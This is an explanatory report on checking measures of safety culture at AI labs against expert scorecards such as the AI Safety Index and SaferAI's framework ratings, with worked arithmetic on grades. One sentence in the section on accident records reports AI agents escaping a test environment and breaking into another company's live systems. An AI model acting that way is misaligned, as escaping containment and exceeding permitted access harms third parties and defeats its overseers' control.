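# Using Expert Ratings and Cross-Lab Scorecards to Check Measures of AI Lab Safety Culture

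## Why outside ratings are used to check measures of lab safety culture

Safety culture is the set of shared beliefs and habits that determine how an organization treats safety when it conflicts with other goals. Experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear agency, introduced the term in their 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), they defined it as the characteristics and attitudes which ensure that safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance". Researchers have since applied the idea to AI labs, the companies that develop frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems). They propose to measure it with staff surveys, interviews and indicators of how people at a lab behave. One way to check whether such a measure works is to compare its scores with outside judgments,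 such as published grades and the assessments of expert panels and former lab employees.

Suppose that four days before a launch, an engineer at an AI lab rechecks an evaluation of whether the new model can help someone carry out a cyberattack. The launch is going ahead because the model did badly, but she notices that the testing software cut off many of its answers halfway. The model may be harmless, or the test may have missed what it can do. The lab's safety framework, its published policy on how it will identify and manage severe risks, may well require a sound evaluation before launch. But it doesn't settle whether she mentions the problem, whether her manager thanks her or asks if she's quite sure, or whether she must show that the result is wrong or someone else must show that it is right. Safety culture is whatever makes some of these responses normal at this lab and others normal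 at its competitor.

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) describe how schedule pressure at NASA reversed the burden of proof before the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost in 1986. At first, engineers had to show that a flight was safe, but eventually those who wanted to stop a launch had to show that it was unsafe.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI can learn from disasters in other fields, argues that culture conditions which safety actions are "available, intelligible, and legitimate", and warns against treating it as a component that an organization can install. In the example, culture affects whether an engineer can say "hold the launch" without sounding absurd, but it will not repair the broken test. Good procedures also don't amount to good culture, since a lab could rerun the evaluation and file the form without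 learning anything. The IAEA's advisers held that sound practices fall short when people carry them out mechanically.

### What the instruments record

A culture instrument is any tool that yields a score or profile of safety culture. A staff survey records what employees say they perceive, such as whether they believe managers would delay a launch over a doubt like the engineer's. An interview protocol, a fixed set of questions with rules for coding the answers, records people's accounts of particular episodes, including what the engineer did, who replied and what happened as a result. Behavioral indicators record evidence of how people acted. *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2022), a report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, lists some that large organizations can track monthly, including near misses, employee concerns, missed audits and staff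 turnover.

All of these assess culture from the outside. According to an IAEA leaflet, an observer sees only how people behave and has to infer the assumptions they share. That inference can easily be wrong.

The same National Academies report describes an example. In late 2019, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the US Federal Aviation Administration surveyed the roughly 7,000 staff of its aviation safety office. The agency didn't publish the results, but excerpts leaked to the press. About a quarter of the staff had answered, and nearly half of the respondents disagreed that the agency makes data-driven safety decisions regardless of external pressure. It is hard to tell how widely the office shared this view, which looks bad for the agency, because the other three quarters could have stayed silent out of contentment, boredom or fear. The agency then set up a confidential reporting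 system, which had gathered about 400 reports by January 2022. That total is also hard to interpret, because the staff could have had 400 worries or 4,000.

The National Academies conclude that surveys tend to capture surface features and passing perceptions. Long observation by an ethnographer gives the deepest understanding, but it is slow, expensive and hard for other researchers to repeat. The Academies advise combining methods. This helps, but the IAEA's advisers foresaw a remaining problem in 1991, which is that everyone who reads a description of good safety culture is likely to reply, "But this is what we do already". People at a lab may say this sincerely, so researchers need to compare the scores with evidence from outside the instrument that produced them.

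### Why accident records cannot serve as the standard

A criterion is the outside standard with which a researcher compares an instrument's scores. Suppose a survey gives one lab 4.1 out of 5 and another lab 3.2. The gap may reflect safety culture, but it may also arise because the second lab hires people who complain more, or because its staff filled in the form the week after a round of layoffs. A researcher can't separate these explanations using the survey alone.

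In industries where errors are frequent, researchers can check measures of safety culture against error rates. The National Academies cite studies in which hospitals whose front-line staff ranked high on "mindfulness" (constant attention to what might go wrong) made fewer errors. They also cite research in which pilots who believed their airline was genuinely committed to safety made fewer errors during audits of flight operations. Meta-analyses, which pool many studies, also find that safety culture can predict accidents and injuries.

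The National Academies point out, however, that this research has dealt with personal safety, such as protective equipment and days away from work, and has offered much less on process safety, the prevention of major accidents. Even industries with decades of records still need more research on the link between culture scores and catastrophes, which is the link that matters for AI.

Accident records are even less useful for checking measures of safety culture at AI labs. Counts of workplace injuries such as falls don't show how a lab handles a dangerous model, and there is no record of catastrophes to use instead. The companies are young, "none much more than a decade old" as Barkett and colleagues note, and there are few of them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades published by a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, covers nine. Even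 if one of those nine had a catastrophe, it would be weak evidence for a measure that had ranked that lab last, because a random ranking would have had a one-in-nine chance of doing the same.

Waiting for more failures to provide data would be dangerous, and a clean record in the meantime proves little. NASA's engineers had documented erosion of the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets for years before *Challenger*, and each safe return seemed to confirm that the erosion was tolerable. A researcher who judged the program by the number of shuttles lost would have found a clean record on the morning of the launch. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance, in which an organization breaks a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and the breach gradually becomes the norm. Barkett and colleagues conclude that the full evidence for their own theory exists only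 after the failure it predicts.

Smaller incidents have now occurred. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the live systems of another company, Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's own report. Incidents like this are evidence about a lab that researchers should use, but they are a poor basis for ranking labs because there are few of them and the count depends partly on who looks for them and who reports them. A lab that searches hard and publishes what it finds can end up with a longer list than a lab that does neither. Willingness to report is itself part of safety culture, so a plain count could lower a lab's score for something the instrument is supposed to detect.

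### What can stand in for accidents

The remaining option is the judgment of people who are outside the lab or have left it. The most convenient form is the scorecard, a published comparison that scores or grades labs on safety practices. The example most readers will know is the *AI Safety Index* (the Index). For its Summer 2026 edition, seven reviewers graded each lab from A to F using public material and a company survey. Scorecards are free to use and judge several labs by the same rules, but their makers rarely designed them mainly to measure culture.

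A researcher can also ask a panel of outside experts about a lab's culture directly, but their answers are limited by what they have seen. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), most third-party assessments of frontier AI rely on public information and publicly accessible products, and comparatively few look at safety culture at all. In the nuclear industry, by contrast, the IAEA visits facilities and reviews documents and procedures on site when it assesses their safety culture (*International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025). Brundage and colleagues want auditors of AI labs to have similar access, including interviews with staff, which might reveal a habit of cutting corners. Auditing of that depth did not yet exist when they wrote. Until it does, experts' opinions of a lab's culture will be based largely on what the lab and the press have published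 about it.

Former employees have seen how a lab works from the inside. Barkett and colleagues point to the public accounts of Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders, and suggest that researchers study such testimony in aggregate, since agreement between independent accounts would count for more than any single one. This seems right, but all three men left the same lab, OpenAI, so their accounts can't show whether it was better or worse than its competitors. Departures are also an ambiguous behavioral indicator. Barkett and colleagues concede that the exits of safety researchers are as consistent with organizations learning under difficult conditions as they are with decline.

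### How a substitute criterion goes wrong

Each of these substitutes is somebody's judgment of safety culture, and that judgment can be wrong in several ways that have names in measurement theory.

Criterion contamination is the part of a criterion that reflects something other than the trait it is meant to measure, such as reputation. A lab that publishes long, polished safety reports may get a better grade than an equally careful lab that publishes little. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), two Chinese labs, Zhipu.AI and DeepSeek, received failing overall grades. The institute noted that its grading rewards habits such as self-regulation and information sharing, which count for much less among companies in China. Each failing grade may therefore partly reflect where the lab is based, though the grade alone doesn't show how much.

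Criterion deficiency is the opposite fault, in which a criterion fails to capture part of the trait. A grade based only on published policies leaves out whether an engineer who doubts an evaluation would dare to say so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) includes an item on whether a company has a strong "speak-up culture". xAI, Elon Musk's lab, scored 75% on it because its safety framework includes a promise to protect whistleblowers. xAI scored 50% on "risk culture", with credit for mentioning employee surveys, but the passage quoted in support is about asking staff to forecast AI progress. Neither passage describes what happened when somebody at xAI raised a concern. The scores may be fair ratings of the framework, but they are poor measures of the lab's actual culture.

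Circularity occurs when a measure and the outside rating used to check it agree because both draw on the same evidence or on each other. If a set of behavioral indicators and a scorecard both credit a lab for publishing its whistleblowing policy, they will agree on that point regardless of what the lab's staff experience. In its Summer 2025 report, the Future of Life Institute noted that OpenAI was the only assessed lab that had published its full policy, and that it did so only after media reports revealed highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses (terms that forbid people to criticize the company). Two measures that reward publication would both raise OpenAI's score, even though a scandal over silencing people prompted the publication.

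The halo effect occurs when a rater's general impression of a lab influences their judgments of separate traits. A reviewer who admires a lab's technical safety research might give it a good grade for protecting whistleblowers without checking how it treats them. The effect is hard to detect from the grades alone because good traits sometimes go together. Anthropic leads in five of the six domains of the Summer 2026 Index, which could be due to a halo effect or could equally be because it does better than its competitors at most things.

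These faults can weaken or strengthen the agreement between instrument and criterion. Deficiency tends to weaken it because the two are then measuring partly different things. Circularity strengthens it, as does a halo effect shared by raters and survey respondents. Contamination lowers agreement if a lab's reputation affects the outside grades but not the staff survey, and raises it if employees have absorbed the same press coverage as the graders. When a new survey closely matches the published grades, the survey may be measuring safety culture well or the two may share an error, and a researcher can't tell which from the size of the match.

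### The order of work

Most of the work therefore comes before any comparison of scores. The researcher first chooses ratings that reflect culture, since many scores with "safety" in the title reveal very little about it. The researcher then examines the raters, including who pays them and what they campaign for, and traces which policies, news stories and company statements lie behind both the ratings and the instrument. If little independent evidence remains, the researcher has to collect new judgments from outside experts, under a fixed procedure, and from former employees. The analysis must also allow for how unequally labs disclose information before it ranks them, because a secretive lab and a careless one can get the same poor grade. Testing how well the ratings agree with one another and with the instrument is worthwhile only after these steps. The last step is to compare the scores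 with what the labs go on to do, which is the one kind of evidence that neither the raters nor the instrument's designers could have seen when they settled on their scores.

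## What the AI Safety Index grades and how much of it concerns culture

Most researchers looking for a rating would turn first to the AI Safety Index, because it covers nine labs and comes out twice a year. The Future of Life Institute publishes it to put reputational pressure on labs, believing that competition can reward profit over safety and that visible, comparable grades will counteract this. Its reviewers therefore grade labs on many things, from watermarks to lobbying, and how a lab's people treat a colleague with a safety concern is a small part of the assessment.

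### From evidence to grades

For the Summer 2026 edition, staff at the Future of Life Institute collected facts about every lab on 37 topics, called indicators, such as whether a lab pays outsiders who find flaws in its models. The institute sorts the indicators into six domains. Risk Assessment (six indicators) covers labs' tests for dangerous capabilities, and Current Harms (nine) covers benchmark results, incidents and military use. Safety Frameworks (four) covers published policies on severe risks, and Existential Safety (four) covers plans and research for controlling systems that could match or exceed human abilities. Governance and Accountability (four) covers a lab's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers. Information Sharing (ten) ranges from whether a lab publishes the standing instructions it gives its chatbot to how it lobbies on safety laws.

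The staff chose the labs partly by their rankings on April 11, 2026 on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models. They also looked for continued investment in frontier models and wanted at least one lab each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek no longer had a model in the top ten, but the institute kept it for one more edition.

Most of the evidence is public: research papers, policies, interviews with executives, news reports, and the system cards in which labs describe a new model's abilities and limits. To fill gaps, the institute emailed each lab 35 survey questions on April 20, nearly half of them about whistleblowing policies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied, though Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing questions. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not reply, though xAI had answered the survey for the previous edition. The staff stopped collecting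 evidence on June 3, 2026, so the break-in at Hugging Face that July could not have affected OpenAI's grades.

On the same day, the institute sent the evidence to seven volunteer reviewers who work on machine learning or AI governance. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise. They gave every lab one letter grade per domain, from F to A+, and could add comments. The grading scale describes the performance that earns an A, B, C, D or F. The institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so a reviewer could count whistleblowing more heavily than legal structure.

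The rest is arithmetic. An A+ counts as 4.3 points, an A as 4.0, an A- as 3.7, and so on down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domain scores, so a lab's overall score is

$$S = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{d=1}^{6}\left(\frac{1}{n_d}\sum_{r=1}^{n_d} g_{rd}\right)$$

where $g_{rd}$ is the grade that reviewer $r$ gave the lab in domain $d$, and $n_d$ is the number of reviewers who graded that domain.

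### The Summer 2026 grades

These are the results as they appear in the institute's own table.

| Lab | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance & Accountability | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
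| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The letter grades are cruder than they look, because the institute seems never to round scores up. Anthropic received a C+ for a score of 2.66, which is closer to the 2.7 of a B- than to the 2.3 of a C+. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and xAI missed a passing grade by 0.05. The scores are better than the letters for comparing overall results with a culture instrument, since a letter can turn a trivial difference into a whole step or hide a larger one.

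Copying grades from the table is also safer than copying them from the surrounding text. In the results chapter, the institute gives OpenAI a C+, which contradicts both the C in the table and the score of 2.28. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the C. The institute also writes that no company exceeds a C- on Existential Safety, which would lead most readers to think some lab got one, but the highest grade in the table is a D+.

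### What changed between editions

The Future of Life Institute dates the first edition of its AI Safety Index to November 2024, when seven reviewers graded six labs. The second edition came out in July 2025. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced the third on December 2, 2025, with grades for eight labs. The Summer 2026 edition added Mistral. No newer edition seems to have followed. The institute announced the last two in its newsletter, but by December 2, 2026, it had not announced a Winter 2026 edition there.

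The two latest editions are the easiest to compare because they share 35 indicators. The next table compares the Summer 2026 results with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), for the overall score and the one domain that deals directly with culture.

| Lab | Overall, Winter 2025 | Overall, Summer 2026 | Governance, Winter 2025 | Governance, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
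| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C- | C- |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | D+ | D- |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | D | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F (0.33) | not graded | F |

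The top three labs' scores hardly changed. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C by losing 0.03 points. Scores changed more among the lower-ranked labs, but some of those changes look larger in the ranks than they were. In Winter 2025, only 0.19 points separated xAI in fourth place from Alibaba Cloud in eighth, so a small change in score could move a lab past several others. Meta rose from sixth to fourth by gaining 0.22 points. xAI's score changed much more, falling 0.52 points and taking it from fourth to seventh.

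Some of this movement may come from changes in method. The Future of Life Institute added two indicators to Current Harms, one on how labs respond to serious incidents and one on military use. It also asked labs for more detail about their ties to outside evaluators, and it gave reviewers a guide to new US state laws in addition to the existing guide to Chinese regulation. Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, joined the review panel, which otherwise stayed largely the same.

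None of these changes altered what the Governance domain covers, yet seven of the eight labs that appear in both editions got a different grade in it. Some of the new evidence about OpenAI bears on culture. In January 2026 the company fired an executive who had opposed a planned product feature, though it gave sexual discrimination as the reason. For xAI, which fell from D to F, the only new event in the reviewers' evidence for this domain is its takeover by SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which may or may not have changed how xAI treats engineers with safety concerns.

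Alibaba Cloud's drop from D+ to D- is harder to explain, because its only evidence on reporting culture is a 2021 case that the previous edition had already included. The reviewers may have judged the same facts more harshly, different reviewers may have graded the domain, or the other evidence may have counted for more this time. DeepSeek fell from D to F although the institute had found no public record of whistleblowers, retaliation or leaks there. Its overall grade went from an F in Summer 2025 to a D and back to an F within a year. It would be rash to treat a change like that as a change in safety culture, and researchers who track a lab's culture over time shouldn't expect their own measure to reproduce it.

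### Where culture enters the score

The four indicators in Governance and Accountability are:

- Company Structure and Mandate, on whether a lab's legal form lets it put safety ahead of profit
- Whistleblowing Policy Transparency, on how much of its whistleblowing policy outsiders can read
- Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis, on how well that policy matches international standards
- Reporting Culture and Whistleblowing Track Record, on whether employees can raise safety concerns without fear and trust that somebody will act on them

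Only the last is about culture in the sense used here, and it covers only some aspects of culture. It would include whether the engineer dares to mention the broken evaluation, but not clearly how her colleagues respond once she has. The institute relies on evidence that becomes public, such as whistleblowing cases and departures over safety.

Its share of the overall score is easy to work out if one assumes that reviewers weigh the four indicators equally. It then makes up a quarter of one domain, and the domain is a sixth of the total, so its share is 1/24, or about 4%. Suppose that a lab's reporting culture went from the worst possible to the best possible, from F to A+, and nothing else changed. Its overall score would rise by

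$$\frac{4.3}{24} \approx 0.18 \text{ points.}$$

In the Summer 2026 edition, that improvement would still leave Google DeepMind behind OpenAI, which leads it by 0.27, and OpenAI behind Anthropic. It would change the order near the bottom, where Mistral would pass DeepSeek. A more believable improvement, from D to B, would add only 0.08.

Equal weights are an assumption. Reviewers choose their own, so the real share could be larger or smaller. If reviewers give reporting culture a weight of $w$ within the domain, it can change the overall score by at most $4.3w/6$ points. The maximum is 0.36 points if reporting culture gets half the weight and 0.72 if it gets all of it, since the other five domains would be unaffected.

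Nobody grades reporting culture separately. Reviewers read the evidence on all four indicators and then give each lab one letter grade for the whole domain. The F and the A+ in the calculation show how much culture could count, but the institute has no such grades, even unpublished, unless a reviewer happened to write them down.

The grading scale that guides the reviewers also emphasizes formal arrangements and doesn't mention fear, trust or candor. For Governance and Accountability, an A means clear, enforceable accountability with strong "whistleblowing, legal, and oversight systems", and an F means no credible accountability framework.

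Culture also appears in the Safety Frameworks domain, where the Risk Governance indicator covers clear ownership of risks, independent oversight, "safety-oriented culture" and open disclosure. If reviewers split that indicator evenly among its four subjects, culture would gain another 1/96 of the overall score, or about 1%. But this domain deals with published frameworks, so it has the same weakness as the rating that gave xAI 75% for its speak-up culture. The new indicator on serious incidents is more promising because it covers how a lab behaves after its product has hurt someone. However, reviewers weigh it alongside eight other indicators in Current Harms, including four sets of benchmark results.

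The institute acknowledges in its list of limitations that its focus on practices it can observe and document "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". It adds that labs control what they disclose, that it can't independently verify their claims, and that it has to assume their official reports are truthful. These limits matter more for culture than for, say, watermarking, because an outsider can test watermarking but has no similar way to test a lab's statement that its staff feel free to speak up.

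### Which grade to use

The Index's Governance and Accountability grade is more useful than its overall score for checking a culture instrument. Under equal weights, raising a lab's reporting culture grade from F to A+ adds 0.18 points to the overall score but about 1.1 points, or roughly a full letter, to the domain score. The domain grade also excludes benchmark results and bug bounties.

The domain grade still mixes culture with other factors. Anthropic's evidence includes an unusual legal structure in which a trust gains the power to choose most of the company's board, though the trust's members have no financial stake in the company. This might protect safety when safety conflicts with profit, but it is a legal arrangement that a staff survey could reasonably fail to capture.

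A single grade can also combine opposite findings on policy and culture. Reviewers found that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud were out of line with their policies. The contrast was sharpest at Meta. The institute rated Meta's written policy 4.7 out of 10, not far behind the highest rating, Anthropic's 5.7. But reviewers marked Meta down because it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director and had suppressed dissent in other cases. Its D+ for governance therefore combines a passable policy with a poor record. A very low score on a survey of Meta's staff would disagree with the D+ but might agree well with the part of the grade that concerns culture.

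For this reason, the reviewers' comments are worth reading alongside the grades. The institute quotes some of them in its report, and a few deal with the whistleblowing record, so a researcher can see whether a low grade came from a missing policy or from how the lab treated someone. The comments are too patchy to turn into scores, and the institute chose which ones to quote.

The domain grade also loses detail at the bottom. Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all have an F for governance, so the grade doesn't rank six of the 36 pairs that the nine labs make, and the table has no domain scores that would break the ties. If an instrument finds large differences among these four labs, the Index provides no way to check whether they are real.

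An instrument that measures culture should match the governance grade better than it matches the overall score, while one that mostly reflects a lab's general reputation for safety should match both about equally. With these nine labs, the comparison can't separate culture from reputation, because the two rankings are nearly identical and an instrument that matches one well will almost inevitably match the other. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta take the first four places in both. Alibaba Cloud has a better governance grade than Z.ai, although it is 0.01 points behind overall, and the remaining differences are ties.

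The institute publishes the overall score to two decimal places, which makes it convenient for calculating correlations. But the extra precision comes from averaging in more domains, most of which have little to do with culture, and it doesn't make the score a better criterion.

### What outsiders cannot check

The institute keeps individual grades confidential. This is reasonable, since a reviewer who depends on labs for jobs, data or goodwill may grade more frankly in private. But it also prevents outsiders from calculating how well the reviewers agree, which is usually one of the first things a researcher wants to know about a criterion. A lab's governance score is 2.0 if four reviewers all give it a C, but also if two give it an A and two give it an F. Only the first result would be a usable standard, because the average in the second hides a disagreement.

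The published figures prove that the reviewers disagreed on at least one grade. Mistral has an F in five domains and a D- in the sixth. Its overall score of 0.33 means that its six domain scores add up to about 2.0, and the D- can account for at most 1.0 of that. The other point or so must come from the domains with an F, which would have contributed nothing if the reviewers had agreed on every F. At least one reviewer must therefore have given Mistral a passing grade in at least one of those domains while others failed it. The arithmetic doesn't show which domain it was.

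Reporting culture is the part of the Index closest to safety culture. The institute acknowledges that reviewers disagreed on how to read the evidence for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, a third of the labs. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation. Both observations are accurate, and it isn't obvious what grade should follow from either.

The institute also doesn't report how many of the seven reviewers graded each domain, which affects how much one reviewer can change a result. If all seven graded governance, a reviewer who switched from an F to a C would raise a lab's domain score by 0.29. If only three did, the same switch would raise it by 0.67, about two steps on the letter scale. Because the panel has a new member, some of the changes in governance grades between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 could have come from one reviewer's grades, without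 any change at the labs.

Confidentiality also rules out a proper test for a halo effect, which would require each reviewer's grades across domains. Each reviewer's weights are just as hard to recover, because reviewers were allowed but not required to describe them in the comments.

A researcher relying on the Index could ask the institute how many reviewers graded each lab in the Governance domain and how far apart the highest and lowest grades were. A full set of anonymous grades would be more useful, but readers might guess who gave which grade, because the panel has only seven members, all named, and several have well-known opinions about particular labs. The two figures would reveal much less, and they would be enough to show whether the reviewers agreed on a C or whether it was the average of higher and lower grades.

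## Choosing among other scorecards and commitment trackers

Several other groups rate AI labs on safety. The Future of Life Institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, but some of these other groups publish the reason for every score, so a researcher can check whether the sentence that earned a lab points for culture is evidence of culture. It is often weak evidence, because the raters set out to judge documents, promises or openness.

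Indexes that test models are even less direct measures of safety culture. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) scores how reliably models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones, and a model from a lab where nobody dares to question a launch can still score well.

### SaferAI's reading of safety frameworks

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on risk management, produces the most detailed alternative. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covers SaferAI's July 2025 ratings. The nonprofit has since published a longer study, which scores the 12 companies that had published a safety framework after promising one at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. xAI's 75% for speak-up culture comes from this study.

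SaferAI has sensible reasons for reading only the frameworks and leaving out system cards and research papers. A framework is a formal commitment, while a research paper may describe an experiment that the company has since dropped. Companies also publish very different amounts, so a rater who read everything might favor large companies.

The study has 65 weighted criteria, which SaferAI adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four dimensions that count equally:

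- risk identification, on how a company finds out what could go wrong
- risk analysis and evaluation, on how much risk it accepts and how it would notice that it had exceeded the limit
- risk treatment, on its safeguards
- risk governance, on who decides, who can object and who checks

SaferAI scores each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A 0 means the framework doesn't mention the subject, 50% means moderate coverage with important gaps, and 100% means the highest possible standard. The steps are smaller at the ends because SaferAI thought that distinguishing no mention from a bare mention required more precision. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than loose wording such as "we may consider".

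One researcher first scored three of the dimensions, and a second scored risk governance, which includes culture. Two others then reviewed all the scores, and the group revised them until little disagreement remained. Each culture score therefore began as one person's judgment, and SaferAI doesn't report how often two people scoring independently would have agreed. But it publishes a rationale for each score, with quotations. There are only 36 culture scores (three criteria for 12 companies), so a skeptical researcher could redo them all in a day or two.

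These are the overall scores and the ones that bear on culture.

| Company | Overall | Risk governance | Culture (average of the next three) | Tone from the top | Risk culture | Speak-up culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 63% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 20% | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 47% | 50% | 0% | 90% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 3% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
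| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 12% | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 32% | 10% | 10% | 75% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 17% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 58% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 37% | 25% | 75% | 10% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 12% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% | 10% | 0% |

The median overall score is 18%. SaferAI deliberately set a high standard and estimates that a company with the best existing provision on every criterion would score only 54%.

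The "risk culture" criterion rates the text of companies' frameworks, though its name suggests that a culture instrument should match it. To score well, a framework must either commit to building a strong risk culture or include some components of one, such as risk training and safety drills. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, for describing regular safety drills, interviews with engineering teams about early signs of risk, and "embedding risk-aware practices into the daily work" of its staff. Anthropic scored 50% for mandatory information security training. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less.

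A researcher could at least check whether a company holds the drills and interviews, for example by asking NVIDIA's engineers whether anyone has ever interviewed them. The phrase about daily work is much weaker evidence, since any company could write it. The evidence for "tone from the top" is weaker still. xAI's 50% there rests partly on a sentence in its framework saying that it "seriously considers safety and security".

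The speak-up criterion is the most useful of the three because some of the promises behind it are specific. Anthropic scored 90% for letting staff anonymously report breaches of its framework to the executive responsible for it, and for promising a policy that protects them from retaliation and sends complaints about that executive to the board. Seven companies scored 10% or less. Anthropic also promised not to impose non-disparagement terms that could stop people from raising safety concerns in public, and former employees could say whether they signed such terms.

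The criterion is incomplete even as a measure of published policy. OpenAI got 25% because its framework mentions a whistleblower policy but includes no promise of protection from retaliation. OpenAI publishes its whistleblowing policy as a separate document, which SaferAI's rules exclude. xAI has the second-highest culture score of the 12, although its governance grade in the Summer 2026 Index is an F.

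Culture makes up 10% of the governance dimension, which is a quarter of the total, so it accounts for only 2.5% of the overall score. A lab could also raise its culture score without changing how its managers treat engineers who have doubts. If Meta copied into its framework the best wording that other companies already use, its culture score would rise from 3% to 72%.

SaferAI acknowledges that it takes companies' frameworks at face value, which can overrate companies that don't keep their promises and underrate careful companies that write little down. It points out that xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results. The Future of Life Institute also considers stated commitments an unreliable guide to what labs do.

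### How quickly the framework scores date

SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, from May 2025. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five later versions, the last from July 8, 2026. The main change came in February 2026, when version 3.0 dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause unilaterally. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

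That one change could reorder the top of SaferAI's table. Anthropic scored 50% on the criterion for a policy of halting development, which carries 20% of a group of criteria that is itself 65% of one dimension. The criterion therefore contributed

$$0.25 \times 0.65 \times 0.20 \times 50 \approx 1.6 \text{ points}$$

to Anthropic's overall score. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point. If SaferAI gave the new version nothing on this criterion and left every other score alone, OpenAI would come first. A real rescoring might well give partial credit or raise other scores, so this is only an indication of how fragile the order is.

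Comparing SaferAI's rounds is also risky because it changed which documents it read. In its first round, in October 2024, it read all the public documents it could find, including system cards and research. By July 2025, it was reading only the frameworks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower in July 2025, and some of the fall may come from that change.

Later scores can be compared more safely because SaferAI now keeps its method fixed, but they still depend on how each company words its framework. xAI's score fell from 18% in July 2025 to 16% in the longer study. Between the two ratings, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places in its framework and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind lost credit for replacing the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", though the councils may still meet.

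### Scores that the labs control

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight promises they made to the White House, nearly all in 2023. They turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own words. A company got one point for each indicator that its publications up to December 31, 2024, showed it had met. OpenAI came first with 25 points (83.3%) and Apple last with four (13.3%), and the average was 53%.

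Wang and colleagues used only what the companies had published and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They considered this fairer because each company then controls its own score by deciding what to disclose. The restriction is a serious drawback for researchers studying culture, because labs seldom publish bad news about how they treat their staff.

They also credited a helpful step even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents child sexual exploitation from being detected. Under a similar rule for safety culture, a lab would get credit for opening a reporting channel regardless of what happened to the people who used it.

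One indicator comes close to measuring culture. It covers whether a company empowers its trust and safety team (the staff who deal with misuse and harm to users). To earn the point, a company had to name such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act. Only Google and Inflection did. They had made trust and safety assessments part of their pre-launch process, and they let their teams use a full range of tools to block malicious users. The assessments could matter a great deal to an engineer with a broken evaluation, but the power to block outsiders wouldn't help her with her manager.

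Inflection scored only 36.7% overall. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored at least twice as much without getting this point, so the total is a poor substitute for the one item that matters here. Some companies also received points without doing anything to earn them. Four of the 30 indicators are about labeling AI-generated sound and images, and companies that don't make models that generate sound or images generally received all four, worth 13.3 percentage points.

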